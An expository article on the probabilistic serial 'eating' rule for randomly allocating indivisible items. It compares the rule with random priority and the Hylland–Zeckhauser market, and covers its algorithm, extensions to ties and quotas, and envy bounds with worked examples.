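# Probabilistic serial: allocating indivisible items by simultaneous eating

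## The problem of sharing items that cannot be split

Probabilistic serial (PS) is a rule for allocating items that cannot be split, such as dormitory rooms or school places, among people who rank the items and pay nothing for them. The rule gives each person a probability of receiving each item, and a lottery then decides who gets what. Economists study PS as one answer to the random assignment problem, which many of them call house allocation.

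Suppose two flatmates both want the large room, and whoever misses it must take the small one. If they have ruled out side payments, any definite assignment favours one of them for no reason. They therefore need a lottery, such as a coin toss, which gives each an even chance. The loser will still envy the winner as much as if there had been no toss, so any fairness in the arrangement must lie in the chances they had beforehand.

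Katta and Sethuraman (2004) point out in *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain* that when there is only one item, however many people claim it, a draw with equal chances is really the only fair and efficient solution. Several items make the problem harder because there are many lotteries to choose from and more than one reasonable meaning of "fair" and "efficient". The organiser also has to ask people what they want, and some of them may do better by lying.

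Payments would ease much of this problem, but the organisers of such allocations usually rule them out as unfair. Few university faculties, for example, would let their richer members pay to avoid committee work. The example comes from Hylland and Zeckhauser's *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (1979), the earliest economic treatment of the problem.

### The model

There are n agents and n items, and each agent receives exactly one item. Every agent has a strict ranking of the items, with no ties, and cares only about their own item. Nobody pays. The numbers are equal only for convenience, since dummy items or agents can make up a shortfall on either side. Ruling out ties is a more serious restriction, and Katta and Sethuraman needed a new algorithm, based on network flows, to extend PS to rankings with ties.

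A random assignment is a table giving each agent's probability of receiving each item. Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026), in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, use this one as an illustration:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 2/3 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Each row adds up to 1 because every agent gets one item, and each column adds up to 1 because every item goes to one agent. A row is that agent's lottery. The organiser cannot draw the three lotteries separately, since two agents might then win the same item. But by a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, any table with these row and column sums is the average of some lottery over complete assignments. In this example, the lottery gives agents 1, 2 and 3 the items b, a, c with probability 2/3, the items a, c, b with probability 1/4, and the items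 a, b, c with probability 1/12. Adding up the cases gives every entry in the table. Since the theorem covers every such table, we can work with tables and leave the draw until the end.

In a common variant there are more items than agents and each agent gets a bundle, as when teams pick players in a sports draft. An agent's ranking of single items is then not enough to determine how it compares bundles, so authors often assume additive values, meaning a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values. Bundles also allow a weaker standard of fairness after the draw. An allocation is EF1 (envy-free up to one item) if any agent's envy of another can be eliminated by removing one item from the other's bundle.

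### Rankings, utilities and stochastic dominance

A ranking is ordinal information, which gives the order of an agent's preferences but not their strength. Two people can rank three rooms identically even if one would hardly mind getting the second-best room and the other would hate it. Cardinal preferences also include strength. They are usually expressed as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, numbers assigned to the items so that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher average, or expected, utility.

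Most working systems collect only rankings. *Two axiomatic approaches to the probabilistic serial mechanism* (Hashimoto, Hirata and colleagues, 2014) lists the usual justifications, which are that people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences and that ordinal rules are simpler to run. But from rankings alone, the organiser often cannot tell which of two lotteries a person would prefer.

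An agent's ranking of the items is sometimes enough to determine which of two lotteries the agent prefers. One lottery stochastically dominates another for an agent if, for every k, it gives at least as high a chance of getting one of the agent's k best items. Suppose an agent ranks a above b above c, and write lotteries as the chances of a, b and c in that order. The lottery (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) dominates (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) because the chance of a is 1/2 against 1/3, and the chance of a or b is 3/4 against 2/3. The dominant lottery gives a lower chance of b, but only because that probability has moved to a, which the agent prefers.

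A dominating lottery is at least as good for every utility function that fits the ranking. To see why, write u(a), u(b) and u(c) for the utilities and build up the expected utility in steps:

expected utility = u(c) + [u(b) − u(c)] × (chance of a or b) + [u(a) − u(b)] × (chance of a)

The agent always gets at least u(c), plus u(b) − u(c) if it draws b or better, plus a further u(a) − u(b) if it draws a. Both differences are positive because the utilities fit the ranking, so raising either chance raises expected utility. The same argument works with more items. Conversely, if one lottery gives a lower chance of getting one of the k best items than another does, an agent who values those k at nearly 1 and the rest at nearly 0 will prefer the other lottery. One lottery therefore dominates another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function consistent with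 the ranking. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (2024) builds its results on this equivalence.

Many pairs of lotteries are not comparable in this way. For example, (2/5, 3/5, 0) gives a lower chance of a than (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) but no risk of c. If the utilities of a, b and c are 100, 10 and 0, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) has the higher expected utility, 52.5 against 46. If they are 100, 80 and 0, (2/5, 3/5, 0) has the higher expected utility, 88 against 70. Both sets of utilities produce the same ranking of the items, so a rule that collects only rankings cannot distinguish between them.

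### What a good rule should satisfy

A property can be judged *ex ante*, before the lottery is drawn, or *ex post*, on the allocation actually drawn. The flatmates' coin toss is free of envy ex ante but not ex post.

Envy before the draw can be defined ordinally, from agents' rankings, or cardinally, from their utilities. A random assignment is sd-envy-free ("sd" for stochastic dominance) if, under each agent's ranking, that agent's lottery stochastically dominates every other agent's lottery. It is envy-free in expectation if, given the agents' utilities, no agent expects more utility from another's lottery than from their own. Sd-envy-freeness is stronger because it is equivalent to envy-freeness in expectation for all utilities that fit the rankings. Because stochastic dominance cannot compare some lotteries, there is also weak sd-envy-freeness, which requires only that no agent's lottery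 be strictly dominated by another's under their own ranking. A more modest requirement, equal treatment of equals, is that agents with the same ranking get the same lottery.

Efficiency has three grades. A definite assignment is Pareto efficient if no other assignment is better for someone and worse for nobody.

- A random assignment is *ex post efficient* if some lottery over Pareto efficient assignments produces it.
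- It is *ordinally efficient*, or sd-efficient, if no other random assignment is at least as good for everyone, and better for someone, by stochastic dominance.
- It is *ex ante Pareto efficient* if no other lottery gives everyone at least as much expected utility and someone more.

Ex ante efficiency implies ordinal efficiency, because a change that is an improvement by stochastic dominance also raises expected utility. Ordinal efficiency implies ex post efficiency. If a lottery sometimes led to an assignment that everyone could improve on, moving that probability to the better assignment would improve the lottery.

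Hylland and Zeckhauser use an example with three people to show how far apart the grades of efficiency can be. Two of them have utilities of 100, 10 and 0 for items A, B and C, and the third has utilities of 100, 80 and 0. If everyone has an equal chance of each item, their expected utilities are 36⅔, 36⅔ and 60. Every possible draw is Pareto efficient, since all three rank the items alike and any swap hurts someone. The equal split is also ordinally efficient, because the three chances of A must add up to 1 and the three chances of A or B to 2, so nobody can gain by stochastic dominance unless another person loses. Yet all three would do better if the third person got B for certain and the other two tossed a coin for A. Expected utilities would then be 50, 50 and 80, an improvement that cannot be identified from the rankings alone.

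The remaining property is strategyproofness, which means that no agent can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever the others report. For a rule that collects rankings, this must hold for every utility function compatible with the agent's true ranking, as *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* (2026) explains. Weak strategyproofness rules out only lies that give the agent a lottery that strictly dominates the one from truthful reporting, so it still allows lies that raise expected utility under some utility functions but not others.

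### Random priority

Two solutions were available before PS. The simpler is random priority (RP), also called random serial dictatorship. The organiser puts the agents in a uniformly random order, and each in turn takes the remaining item they like most. The resulting random assignment is the average of the outcomes over all n! orders.

Suppose agent 1 ranks the items a, b, c, agent 2 ranks them a, c, b, and agent 3 ranks them b, a, c. There are six orders:

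| Order of choosing | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a | c | b |
| 1, 3, 2 | a | c | b |
| 2, 1, 3 | b | a | c |
| 2, 3, 1 | c | a | b |
| 3, 1, 2 | a | c | b |
| 3, 2, 1 | c | a | b |

Counting down the columns shows that agent 1 receives a, b and c with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. Agent 2 receives a or c with probability 1/2 each, and agent 3 receives b with probability 5/6 and c with probability 1/6.

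Under RP, participants only need to rank the items, or they can choose in person instead. They have no reason to lie, because an agent's report affects neither their place in the order nor what earlier agents have taken. *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free* (Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports that colleges commonly use RP for dormitory rooms and organisers use it for oversubscribed tickets. The paper also covers extensions to bundles, with either one random order for all rounds or a new one each round. RP is ex post efficient, but it can fail both ordinal efficiency and sd-envy-freeness.

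### The Hylland–Zeckhauser market

Hylland and Zeckhauser took up the problem partly because of a difficulty at their own university, Harvard. In 1975 and 1976, Harvard assigned freshmen to residential houses by a rank-ordering procedure, and rather few students got their first choice. In 1977 the college switched to a system that filled first choices before second choices. This gave students a strong incentive to avoid naming a popular house, and administrators believed that many did so.

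The proposed remedy is a market in probabilities. Each participant states a utility for every item and receives the same budget of artificial money, say 1 unit, which is worthless outside the market. An item's price is for a probability of 1, so a 0.4 chance of an item priced at 2 costs 0.8. The probabilities in each participant's lottery must sum to 1. For each participant, the mechanism buys the affordable lottery with the highest expected utility, choosing the cheapest if several tie. Prices must make total demand for each item equal exactly one whole item, and Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that such prices always exist.

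In the example with utilities 100, 10, 0 (twice) and 100, 80, 0, prices of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C lead to the improved assignment, which could not be found from the rankings alone. The two people who care mainly about A each spend their budget on half of A and take half of C, which is free. The other person can afford either half of A or all of B, and prefers B.

Equal budgets make the result envy-free in expectation, because everyone can afford everyone else's lottery and so nobody prefers another's to the one they chose. The outcome is also ex ante Pareto efficient if the stated utilities are true.

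That proviso matters in small groups. For example, if three people have utilities of 100, 90 and 0, of 100, 60 and 0, and of 100, 10 and 0 for three items, the second person can raise their expected utility from 53.3 to 55.0 by reporting 77.46 instead of 60 for the second item. Hylland and Zeckhauser expected the incentive to misreport to shrink in large groups, where a single report barely moves prices. In a version with 81 people and 27 places of each kind, the corresponding person loses by any misstatement. Zhou proved in 1990 that no rule based on utilities can combine strategyproofness, ex ante efficiency and equal treatment of equals.

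The other drawbacks are practical. Participants must put numbers on their preferences, and Hylland and Zeckhauser conceded that some would not bother to do this carefully. Finding the prices is also hard. Liu, Tao and Yan (2026), in *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria*, proved that computing an exact equilibrium is as hard as computing an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game. They also gave a fast approximate method. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, it gives each agent a lottery within about 0.076 of the best one affordable at the computed prices, though agents may overspend their budgets by a similar margin.

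### The origin of probabilistic serial

PS began as a solution to a narrower problem. In *Scheduling with Opting Out*, Crès and Moulin (2001) studied a server that processes one job per unit of time. All users prefer earlier slots, so they share a single ranking, but their deadlines differ, and a slot after a user's deadline is worth nothing to that user. In this setting PS makes users better off than RP does and serves more of them on average, but the gain is a couple of percentage points at most and vanishes as the number of users grows. Both rules are strategyproof here. In *A simple random assignment problem with a unique solution*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2002, submitted in 1999) showed that PS is the only rule for this common-ranking problem that is both ordinally efficient and envy-free.

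Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001) extended PS to arbitrary strict rankings in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*. They wanted a rule between RP and the Hylland–Zeckhauser market, one that needs only rankings but is fairer and more efficient than RP. In PS, all agents "eat" probability from their best remaining item at the same speed, and the shares they eat become their chances in the lottery. The rule is ordinally efficient and sd-envy-free, but it is no longer strategyproof once rankings can differ freely.

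## How the eating procedure works

PS treats each item as if it were a loaf of bread of size 1 that agents can share. At time 0, every agent starts eating their favourite loaf at a speed of one loaf per unit of time, and several agents may eat the same loaf at once. When a loaf runs out, each agent who was eating it moves immediately to their favourite of the loaves that remain. By time 1, each agent has eaten the equivalent of one loaf, and since there are as many loaves as agents, no bread is left.

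The agents do none of this themselves. They hand in their rankings, and a computer works out what they would have eaten.

### The algorithm

Nobody changes loaf except when one runs out, so the computer can jump from each such moment to the next instead of following the clock continuously. Each jump is one stage of the algorithm:

1. For each agent, find the best item that has not run out.
2. For each item that someone is eating, divide the amount left by the number of agents eating it. This is how long the item will last. The shortest of these times is the length of the stage.
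3. Add the length of the stage to each agent's share of the item they are eating, and reduce the items accordingly.
4. Move the clock forward by the same length. Stop if it has reached 1, and otherwise return to step 1.

In pseudocode:

```
time = 0
left[j] = 1 for every item j
share[i][j] = 0 for every agent i and item j

while time < 1:
    for each agent i:
        target[i] = best item j for i with left[j] > 0
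    for each item j:
        eaters[j] = number of agents i with target[i] = j
    step = smallest left[j] / eaters[j] over items with eaters[j] > 0
    for each agent i:
        share[i][target[i]] += step
    for each item j:
        left[j] -= step * eaters[j]
    time += step

return share
```

At least one item runs out at every stage, so n items allow at most n stages. The number of stages depends on how much the agents disagree. If they all have different favourites, there is a single stage and everyone gets their first choice for certain. If they all have the same ranking, there are n stages of length 1/n, and everyone gets an equal chance of every item.

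Each stage takes roughly n small calculations, so the whole procedure takes roughly n², or about a million for a thousand agents. A single run of RP takes even less work, but calculating its probabilities directly means going through all n! orders of the agents, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 agents.

### A worked example

Suppose A ranks the items a, b, c, B ranks them b, a, c, and C ranks them a, c, b.

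| Time | A eats | B eats | C eats | Item that runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | a | b | a | a |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | b | b | c | b |
| 3/4 to 1 | c | c | c | c |

At first A and C share item a, so it lasts until time 1/2. B eats item b alone and has eaten half of it by then. A now moves to b, while C, who likes b least, moves to c. A and B share the remaining half of b, so it lasts until time 3/4. Only c is then left. C has already eaten 1/4 of it, and the three agents finish the other 3/4 together at time 1.

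The resulting random assignment is:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

These are the rankings that illustrated RP earlier, with A as agent 1, B as agent 3 and C as agent 2. C has the same lottery under both rules, but B's chance of getting b falls from 5/6 under RP to 3/4 under PS, and A's rises from 1/6 to 1/4. A gets b under RP only if the agents choose in the order C, A, B, which is one of six possible orders. Under PS, A starts eating b when half of it is left and gets half of that.

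### From shares to a draw

The organiser still has to find a lottery that produces this table. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that one exists. To find it, the organiser chooses a complete assignment that uses only positive entries of the table and gives it a probability equal to the smallest entry it uses. The organiser then subtracts that probability from each entry used and repeats the process with what remains.

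In the example we can begin with A–a, B–b, C–c. The entries are 1/2, 3/4 and 1/2, so this assignment gets probability 1/2. After the subtraction, A has 1/4 of b and 1/4 of c, B has the same, and C has 1/2 of a. C must therefore get a in every remaining case, while A and B divide b and c between them in one of two ways. The full lottery is:

| Probability | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
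| 1/2 | a | b | c |
| 1/4 | b | c | a |
| 1/4 | c | b | a |

This method can always find another complete assignment to subtract until every entry is zero. After each subtraction, all the rows and columns still have the same total, r. Any k agents hold kr in total, and no item can account for more than r of that, so they have positive entries for at least k items. Hall's marriage theorem says that a complete assignment exists whenever every group of k agents has at least k items to choose from. Each round also reduces at least one entry to zero, so the process ends. It needs at most n² − 2n + 2 assignments.

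Drawing a winner for each item separately would often fail to give everybody exactly one item. If a went to A or C with equal chances, b to A or B with chances of 1/4 and 3/4, and so on, each agent would have the right chance of each item, but only 5/16 of the draws would give everybody one. In 1/32 of them, A would get all three. Repeating the draw until everybody got one item would make some valid assignments come up more often than they should. A would then have a 60% chance of item a and C only 40%, although they were entitled to equal chances.

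In this example only one lottery fits the table, but often many do. If three agents should each have a 1/3 chance of each of three items, the organiser can produce those odds by drawing with equal probability from all six possible assignments, or from just three that rotate the items among the agents.

### Eating at different speeds

PS belongs to a larger family of rules, which Bogomolnaia and Moulin also introduced, in which agents may eat at different speeds. Agent i has a speed w_i(t) at time t, which can change over time and can be zero for a while. The only requirement is that each agent eats one unit altogether:

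∫ w_i(t) dt = 1, for t from 0 to 1

Agents still eat their best remaining item, and PS is the case where every agent always eats at speed 1. The pseudocode now uses the total speed of the agents eating an item instead of the number of agents, and a stage also ends whenever an agent's speed changes.

Suppose that in the example A eats at speed 2 until time 1/2 and then stops, while B and C eat at speed 1 throughout. Item a runs out at time 1/3, when A has eaten 2/3 of it and C has eaten 1/3. A then eats 1/3 of b. B eats the other 2/3 of b and then 1/3 of c, and C eats the other 2/3 of c. A's lottery improves from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) to (2/3, 1/3, 0), even though A still gets only one item. The higher speed helps because A does all their eating while the popular items are still available. C now has reason to envy A, who has twice C's chance of getting the item they both like best.

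An organiser could use such a head start to favour more senior people without giving them complete priority. Complete priority is the extreme case, in which the first agent eats alone at speed n for a time of 1/n, then the second does the same, and so on. Each agent eats one whole item, so the result is the same as if the agents had chosen items in that order. Speeds can also reflect different entitlements, so someone owed two items can eat at speed 2 throughout and finish with two units.

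Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that a random assignment is ordinally efficient if and only if some choice of eating speeds produces it. Choosing an ordinally efficient assignment therefore amounts to choosing speeds, and equal speeds are the obvious choice when nobody has a better claim than anyone else.

### Ties in the rankings

The procedure assumes that every agent always has a single favourite among the remaining items. This is unrealistic if some items are practically identical. A patient who needs a ventilator, for example, does not care which one they get.

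Suppose that B in the example likes a and b equally, and prefers both to c. If we break the tie in favour of a, all three agents begin with a. A and B each end up with (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), and C with (1/3, 0, 2/3). This assignment is not ordinally efficient, because B could give A 1/3 of a in exchange for 1/3 of b, which would make A better off and B no worse off. Breaking the tie in favour of b avoids this problem. But Katta and Sethuraman point out that in other cases efficiency requires the indifferent agent to eat the other item, or both at once in a particular proportion.

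Their solution is to postpone the choice. An agent with a tie builds up a claim to "a or b" without saying which, and everyone's claims grow at the same speed. A stage ends when some group of agents has claims that would use up all of the group's current favourites. To find out when this happens, take any group Y of agents. Let F(Y) be the number of remaining items that at least one of them ranks top, and let c_i be the claim that agent i brings from earlier stages. The claims exhaust the items after a further time of

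(F(Y) − sum of c_i over the group) / (number of agents in Y)

The stage lasts for the shortest such time over all groups. Agents whose favourites are all gone then receive their claims and start on their next-best items. Agents with a favourite left keep their claims and continue.

In the example, A and C both want only a, so their claims exhaust it at time 1/2. The three agents together want a and b, which would last until time 2/3, so the stage ends at the earlier time, 1/2. A and C get half of a each, while B keeps a claim of 1/2, which only b can now satisfy. A then joins B at b, and their claims exhaust it after a further (1 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4. The last stage and the final table are the same as before. B gets no share of a but is no worse off as a result.

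There are 2ⁿ − 1 groups to compare, too many to check one by one. Katta and Sethuraman avoid this by treating the problem as a flow through a network of pipes. Each agent has an incoming pipe as wide as the agent's claim, and outgoing pipes of unlimited width to all their current favourites. Each item has an outgoing pipe of width 1. The claims are compatible exactly when the network can carry all of them at once. Standard algorithms can quickly find when the network becomes full and which group fills it. Without ties, each agent has only one outgoing pipe and the method reduces to ordinary PS.

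### Several items per agent

If each agent should receive q items, the simplest change is to let agents eat until time q instead of time 1. Bojko (2020), in *The Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms with Minimum Quotas*, notes that we could equally well replace each agent with q clones who have the same ranking and run the ordinary procedure.

Suppose two agents, A and B, are to get two items each. A ranks the items w, x, y, z, and B ranks them w, y, x, z. They share w until time 1/2. Then A eats all of x while B eats all of y, and from time 3/2 they share z. Each ends up with a half chance of w and a half chance of z. If the organiser drew separately for w and z, half of the draws would give one agent three items and the other only one. A joint lottery can instead give w to one agent and z to the other, so both always get two. Similarly, *Simultaneously Achieving Ex-ante and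 Ex-post Fairness* constructs a lottery with the PS probabilities in which every allocation is EF1.

All this assumes additive values, but a student might want two courses only if they can take both. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives* (2025) discusses Bundled Probabilistic Serial, a version in which agents eat shares of whole bundles, using up all the items in a bundle together. It is ordinally efficient and free of envy before the draw, but it does not limit envy afterwards.

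The draw is also harder with bundles. Suppose three agents want the pairs ab, bc and ac. Two agents are eating each item, so everything runs out at time 1/2, when each agent has a half share of the pair they want. But any two of these pairs share an item, so a draw can give at most one agent their pair. No lottery can give all three a chance of 1/2 unless it sometimes assigns more items than there are.

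### Quotas and other constraints

An upper limit on a single item is easy to include. A school with 30 places counts as a loaf of size 30, and eating stops at time 1 even if some places are left. Other rules are harder to include, such as reserving school places for local children or requiring each university student to take courses in different subjects. The organiser then has to make sure that the eating never reaches a point from which no permitted table is possible, and that a lottery over permitted assignments can produce the final table.

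*Assignment Mechanisms under Distributional Constraints* (Ashlagi, Saberi and Shameli, 2018) gives an example of a table of probabilities that satisfies a constraint on average but can't be produced by any lottery over assignments that satisfy it. There are two schools and three students, and each school must admit at least one student from every pair. A table that gives every student a 1/2 chance of each school satisfies this on average. But in any assignment, one of the schools gets at most one student, so there is a pair from which it admits nobody.

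Budish, Che and colleagues (2013), in *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms*, identified a large class of constraints that do not cause this problem. Each constraint limits the total of some set of cells in the table. A collection of constraints is a hierarchy if any two of its sets are either separate or nested. If the constraints can be divided into two hierarchies and all the limits are whole numbers, every table that satisfies them is the average of a lottery over assignments that also satisfy them. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem is the special case in which the rows form one hierarchy and the columns the other. Limits on a school's total intake and on its intake from one district can belong to the same hierarchy because their sets are nested. Limits on boys and on children from one district generally cannot, because the two groups partly overlap.

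Budish, Che and colleagues (2012) show in *Online Appendices for Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms* that two hierarchies always produce a "totally unimodular" system of constraints, which means that every square submatrix of its coefficient matrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1. The permitted tables therefore form a solid shape whose corners all have whole-number entries. Each corner is a definite assignment, and every permitted table is a weighted average of these assignments.

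With upper limits of this kind, agents eat as usual until they reach a limit, and then those it affects move to their next-best item. *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (Garg, Tao and Végh, 2025) describes a more general version with a limit ρ(S) on how much the agents can eat from each set S of items. The limits must be submodular, meaning that ρ(X) + ρ(Y) ≥ ρ(X ∩ Y) + ρ(X ∪ Y) for all sets X and Y. At each stage, the algorithm closes every item in any set whose limit has been reached. In ordinary PS, ρ(S) is the number of items in S. If the limits are whole numbers, a suitable lottery again exists.

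#### Looking ahead

Even if agents stop eating at the stated limits, they can reach a point where no valid allocation is possible. *The vigilant eating rule* (Aziz and Brandl, 2022) gives an example with two agents who both prefer item a to item b. Each agent must get one unit in total, both items must be used up, and agent 1's share of a plus agent 2's share of b may not exceed 1/2. Under ordinary eating, each agent has half of a at time 1/2, which is within the limit. But each must then take half of b, which raises the restricted sum to 1.

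The constraints imply an unstated limit on agent 1's share of item a. If agent 1 gets x of a, agent 2 must get the other 1 − x, and therefore x of item b. The restricted total is 2x, so x cannot exceed 1/4. Aziz and Brandl's rule enforces such limits by letting agents eat an item only while some permitted table contains everything eaten so far. Both agents eat a until time 1/4, when agent 1 has to switch to b. Agent 2 finishes a at time 3/4 and then also eats b. Agent 1 ends up with 1/4 of a and 3/4 of b, and agent 2 with 3/4 of a and 1/4 of b.

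The computer solves a linear program to check whether a permitted table can still be reached. The procedure needs at most mn rounds for n agents and m items. It can also handle ties by letting agents build up claims to a set of equally good items, as in Katta and Sethuraman's method. The result is always ordinally efficient among the permitted tables, but envy may be unavoidable if the constraints favour some agents over others.

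The vigilant eating rule includes some familiar procedures as special cases. Without constraints or ties, it is PS. If only definite assignments are allowed, agents cannot share an item, so they take turns choosing in an order of priority. The rule gives the same result as deferred acceptance if schools have strict priorities over students and the assignment must be stable, meaning that no student would rather have a place that went to someone with lower priority. Deferred acceptance is the standard procedure in which students apply down their lists and schools provisionally keep the applicants with the highest priority.

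With constraints, some ordinally efficient tables can no longer be produced by any choice of eating speeds. Aziz and Brandl give an example with three agents who have different favourites, where the only permitted tables are two basic tables and their averages. The first table gives every agent a 1/2 chance of their favourite, and the second gives every agent a 1/3 chance of each item. The second is efficient among the permitted tables because it gives each agent a better chance of avoiding their worst item. But each agent eats as much of their favourite as possible, so the procedure produces the first table whatever the speeds.

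McLennan, Takayama and Tamura (2025), in *Efficient Computationally Tractable School Choice Mechanisms*, propose a related rule, due to Balbuzanov, for schools whose priorities divide students into just two classes. They say it works especially well if each student has a safe school, one certain to admit them if they do not get a place they prefer. Ashlagi and colleagues treat quotas for different types of student, such as those from different neighbourhoods, more flexibly. Students switch schools when they are about to break a quota, but the final lottery may miss each quota by up to the number of types. With three types of student, a miss of three places may matter little to a large school but could be serious for a small one.

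#### Minimum quotas

Minimum quotas are common enough that a simpler method would be useful. A basketball club needs five players, and a student project may need a certain number of people to be worth running. In *Random Matching with Minimums*, Sandholtz and Tai (2026) give a fast algorithm for agents who receive one place each. They present it as the first practical algorithm for this problem, although Bojko described the same rule in 2020.

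The procedure compares the amount left to eat with the shortfall, which is the total amount by which items are below their minimums. At time t, n agents have n(1 − t) units left to eat. As long as this exceeds the shortfall, agents eat as usual. Once the two are equal, every item that has met its minimum closes, and agents can eat only from the others until those reach their minimums too.

Sandholtz and Tai illustrate the rule with three agents and three items, here called projects x, y and z. Each project has room for two agents, and x and y need at least one each. Agents 1 and 2 rank the projects x, y, z, and agent 3 ranks them z, x, y. Without minimums, all three agents would get their first choice and nobody would do y. With the minimums, the agents eat their favourites until time 2/3. By then x has received 4/3 units, which is more than its minimum, but y has received none of the 1 unit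 it needs. The agents have exactly 1 unit left to eat between them, so x and z close and all three eat y for the remaining 1/3 of the time. Each agent ends up with a 2/3 chance of their favourite project and a 1/3 chance of y. The organiser can produce these chances by picking one of the three agents at random to do y and giving the other two their first choice.

In this version, a stage ends when an item fills up or reaches its minimum, when the remaining eating equals the shortfall, or when the clock reaches 1, so with m items there are at most 2m + 2 stages. Balbuzanov's more general method starts from a list of all permitted assignments, which soon becomes too long to be practical. For 10 agents and 12 single-place items with no minimums, the list has 239,500,800 entries. Sandholtz and Tai also extend their rule to agents who each need several different items, but the number of constraints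 then grows very quickly. They leave open whether a step-by-step algorithm exists for this case.

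## Theorems on fairness before and after the draw

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that PS is sd-envy-free, so no agent has reason to prefer another's chances to their own. RP can cause limited envy. Both results concern only the chances before the draw. When each agent receives several items, two lotteries with the same chances can have very different outcomes, so the organiser also needs to choose the lottery carefully.

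### Why nobody prefers another lottery

For any agent and any number k, let T be the time at which the last of the agent's k best items runs out. Until then, at least one of these items is available, so the agent eats nothing else and, at a speed of 1, eats exactly T units of them. Everyone else eats at the same speed, so nobody can eat more than T units of these items before they run out. The agent's chance of getting one of their k best items is therefore at least as high as it would be with anyone else's lottery. Since this is true for every k, the agent's lottery stochastically dominates all the others.

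In the worked example, A's two best items, a and b, are gone by time 3/4, so A has a 3/4 chance of getting one of them. B also has a 3/4 chance, but only of getting b, and C has a 1/2 chance of getting one of the two.

The proof depends only on the agent's own ranking and the equal speeds, so a truthful agent has no envy even if everyone else has lied. The proof also implies a guaranteed minimum when each agent gets one item. The n agents' chances of getting one of a truthful agent's k favourite items add up to k, and nobody has a higher chance than that agent. That agent's chance is therefore at least k/n, which is what they would have if everyone had an equal chance of every item.

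Some papers use sd-envy-freeness to mean the weak version of the property. This matters for the comparison with RP, because an assignment can satisfy the weak version even if an agent would envy another under some utilities.

### How much envy random priority allows

In the worked example, the two rules give A and B these chances:

| | A gets a | A gets a or b | B gets a | B gets a or b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
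| RP | 1/2 | 4/6 | 0 | 5/6 |
| PS | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

Under RP, neither lottery dominates the other by A's ranking. A's own lottery gives a better chance of a, while B's gives a better chance of avoiding c. If A values a at 100 and c at 0, A envies B whenever A values b at more than 75. With b at 90, for example, A expects 65 from their own lottery and would expect 75 from B's. Under PS, with the same utilities, A expects 72.5 from their own lottery and would expect 67.5 from B's.

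The envy arises because C competes with A for item a but does not want b. If the agents choose in the order A, C, B, then A takes a, C takes c, and B still gets b. If A and B swap places, B takes b, C takes a, and A is left with c. B gets a good item in both orders, but A gets one only in the first.

RP is not envy-free, even though everyone has the same chance of each place in the order and nobody can gain by submitting another person's ranking. Connor and colleagues found the mistaken belief that these properties make RP envy-free in conversations with other researchers, in an answer from ChatGPT and, until recently, in Wikipedia. It is mistaken because submitting B's ranking would not give A the lottery that B has now. Two people would then be competing for b, and A's chances of a, b and c would be 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, compared with B's present chances of 0, 5/6 and 1/6.

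#### The worst case

We can measure A's envy of B by dividing the utility A would expect from B's lottery by the utility A expects from their own, assuming no item is worth less than zero. In the worked example, if c is worthless to A, this ratio approaches 5/4 as b's value to A approaches a's.

The ratio can never exceed 2 under RP. Each order in which A chooses before B has a counterpart in which the two swap places. When A goes first, A likes their own item at least as much as B's, which was still available when A chose. In the swapped order, B chooses from the same items A had, because the same people have already chosen, so A likes B's item no more than the one A got by going first. Across the two orders, B's items are therefore worth at most twice as much to A as A's own, even if A gets nothing of value when B goes first.

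The true maximum is √2, or about 1.414. *Breaking the Envy Cycle* (2023) gave a sequence of examples that approach this figure, and Connor and colleagues proved in July 2026 that no example can exceed it. They fix the order of the other agents and consider all the ways of inserting A and B. They then use convexity to show that the worst case for their bound occurs when A values every item at 1 or 0.

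Imagine the other agents choosing without A and B, and look at the items left before anyone has chosen, after one agent has chosen, and so on. Let p be the number of these points at which at least one item that A values is left, and q the number at which at least two are left. The ratio is then at most

1 + 2q(p − q) / [p(p + 1) + q(q + 1)]

In the worked example, C is the only other agent. Both a and b are available before C chooses and only b remains afterwards, so p = 2 and q = 1, and the formula gives 5/4. For large p, the bound is highest when q is about 41% of p, where it approaches √2.

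A group of 12 is enough to get fairly close. Suppose A wants only a or b and slightly prefers a. B's favourite is b. The other ten agents share a ranking that puts a fifth and b last. Under RP, A has a 61% chance of getting a or b and B has an 84% chance, so the ratio is about 1.37. Under PS, both have an 8/11 chance, or about 73%.

PS therefore has a real but limited advantage over RP. In the worst case under RP, an agent expects about 71% of the utility they would expect from another agent's lottery. The worst cases also arise only when A is nearly indifferent between the good items and gets almost no utility from the rest. If c is worth half as much as a, the ratio in the worked example cannot exceed 1.1.

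Using RP repeatedly does not remove the envy. Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020), in *Best of Both Worlds*, consider a group that shares out the same items repeatedly, using each possible order of the agents in turn. This evens out the advantage of going first, but A's average outcome matches the RP probabilities, so A can still envy B in the long run.

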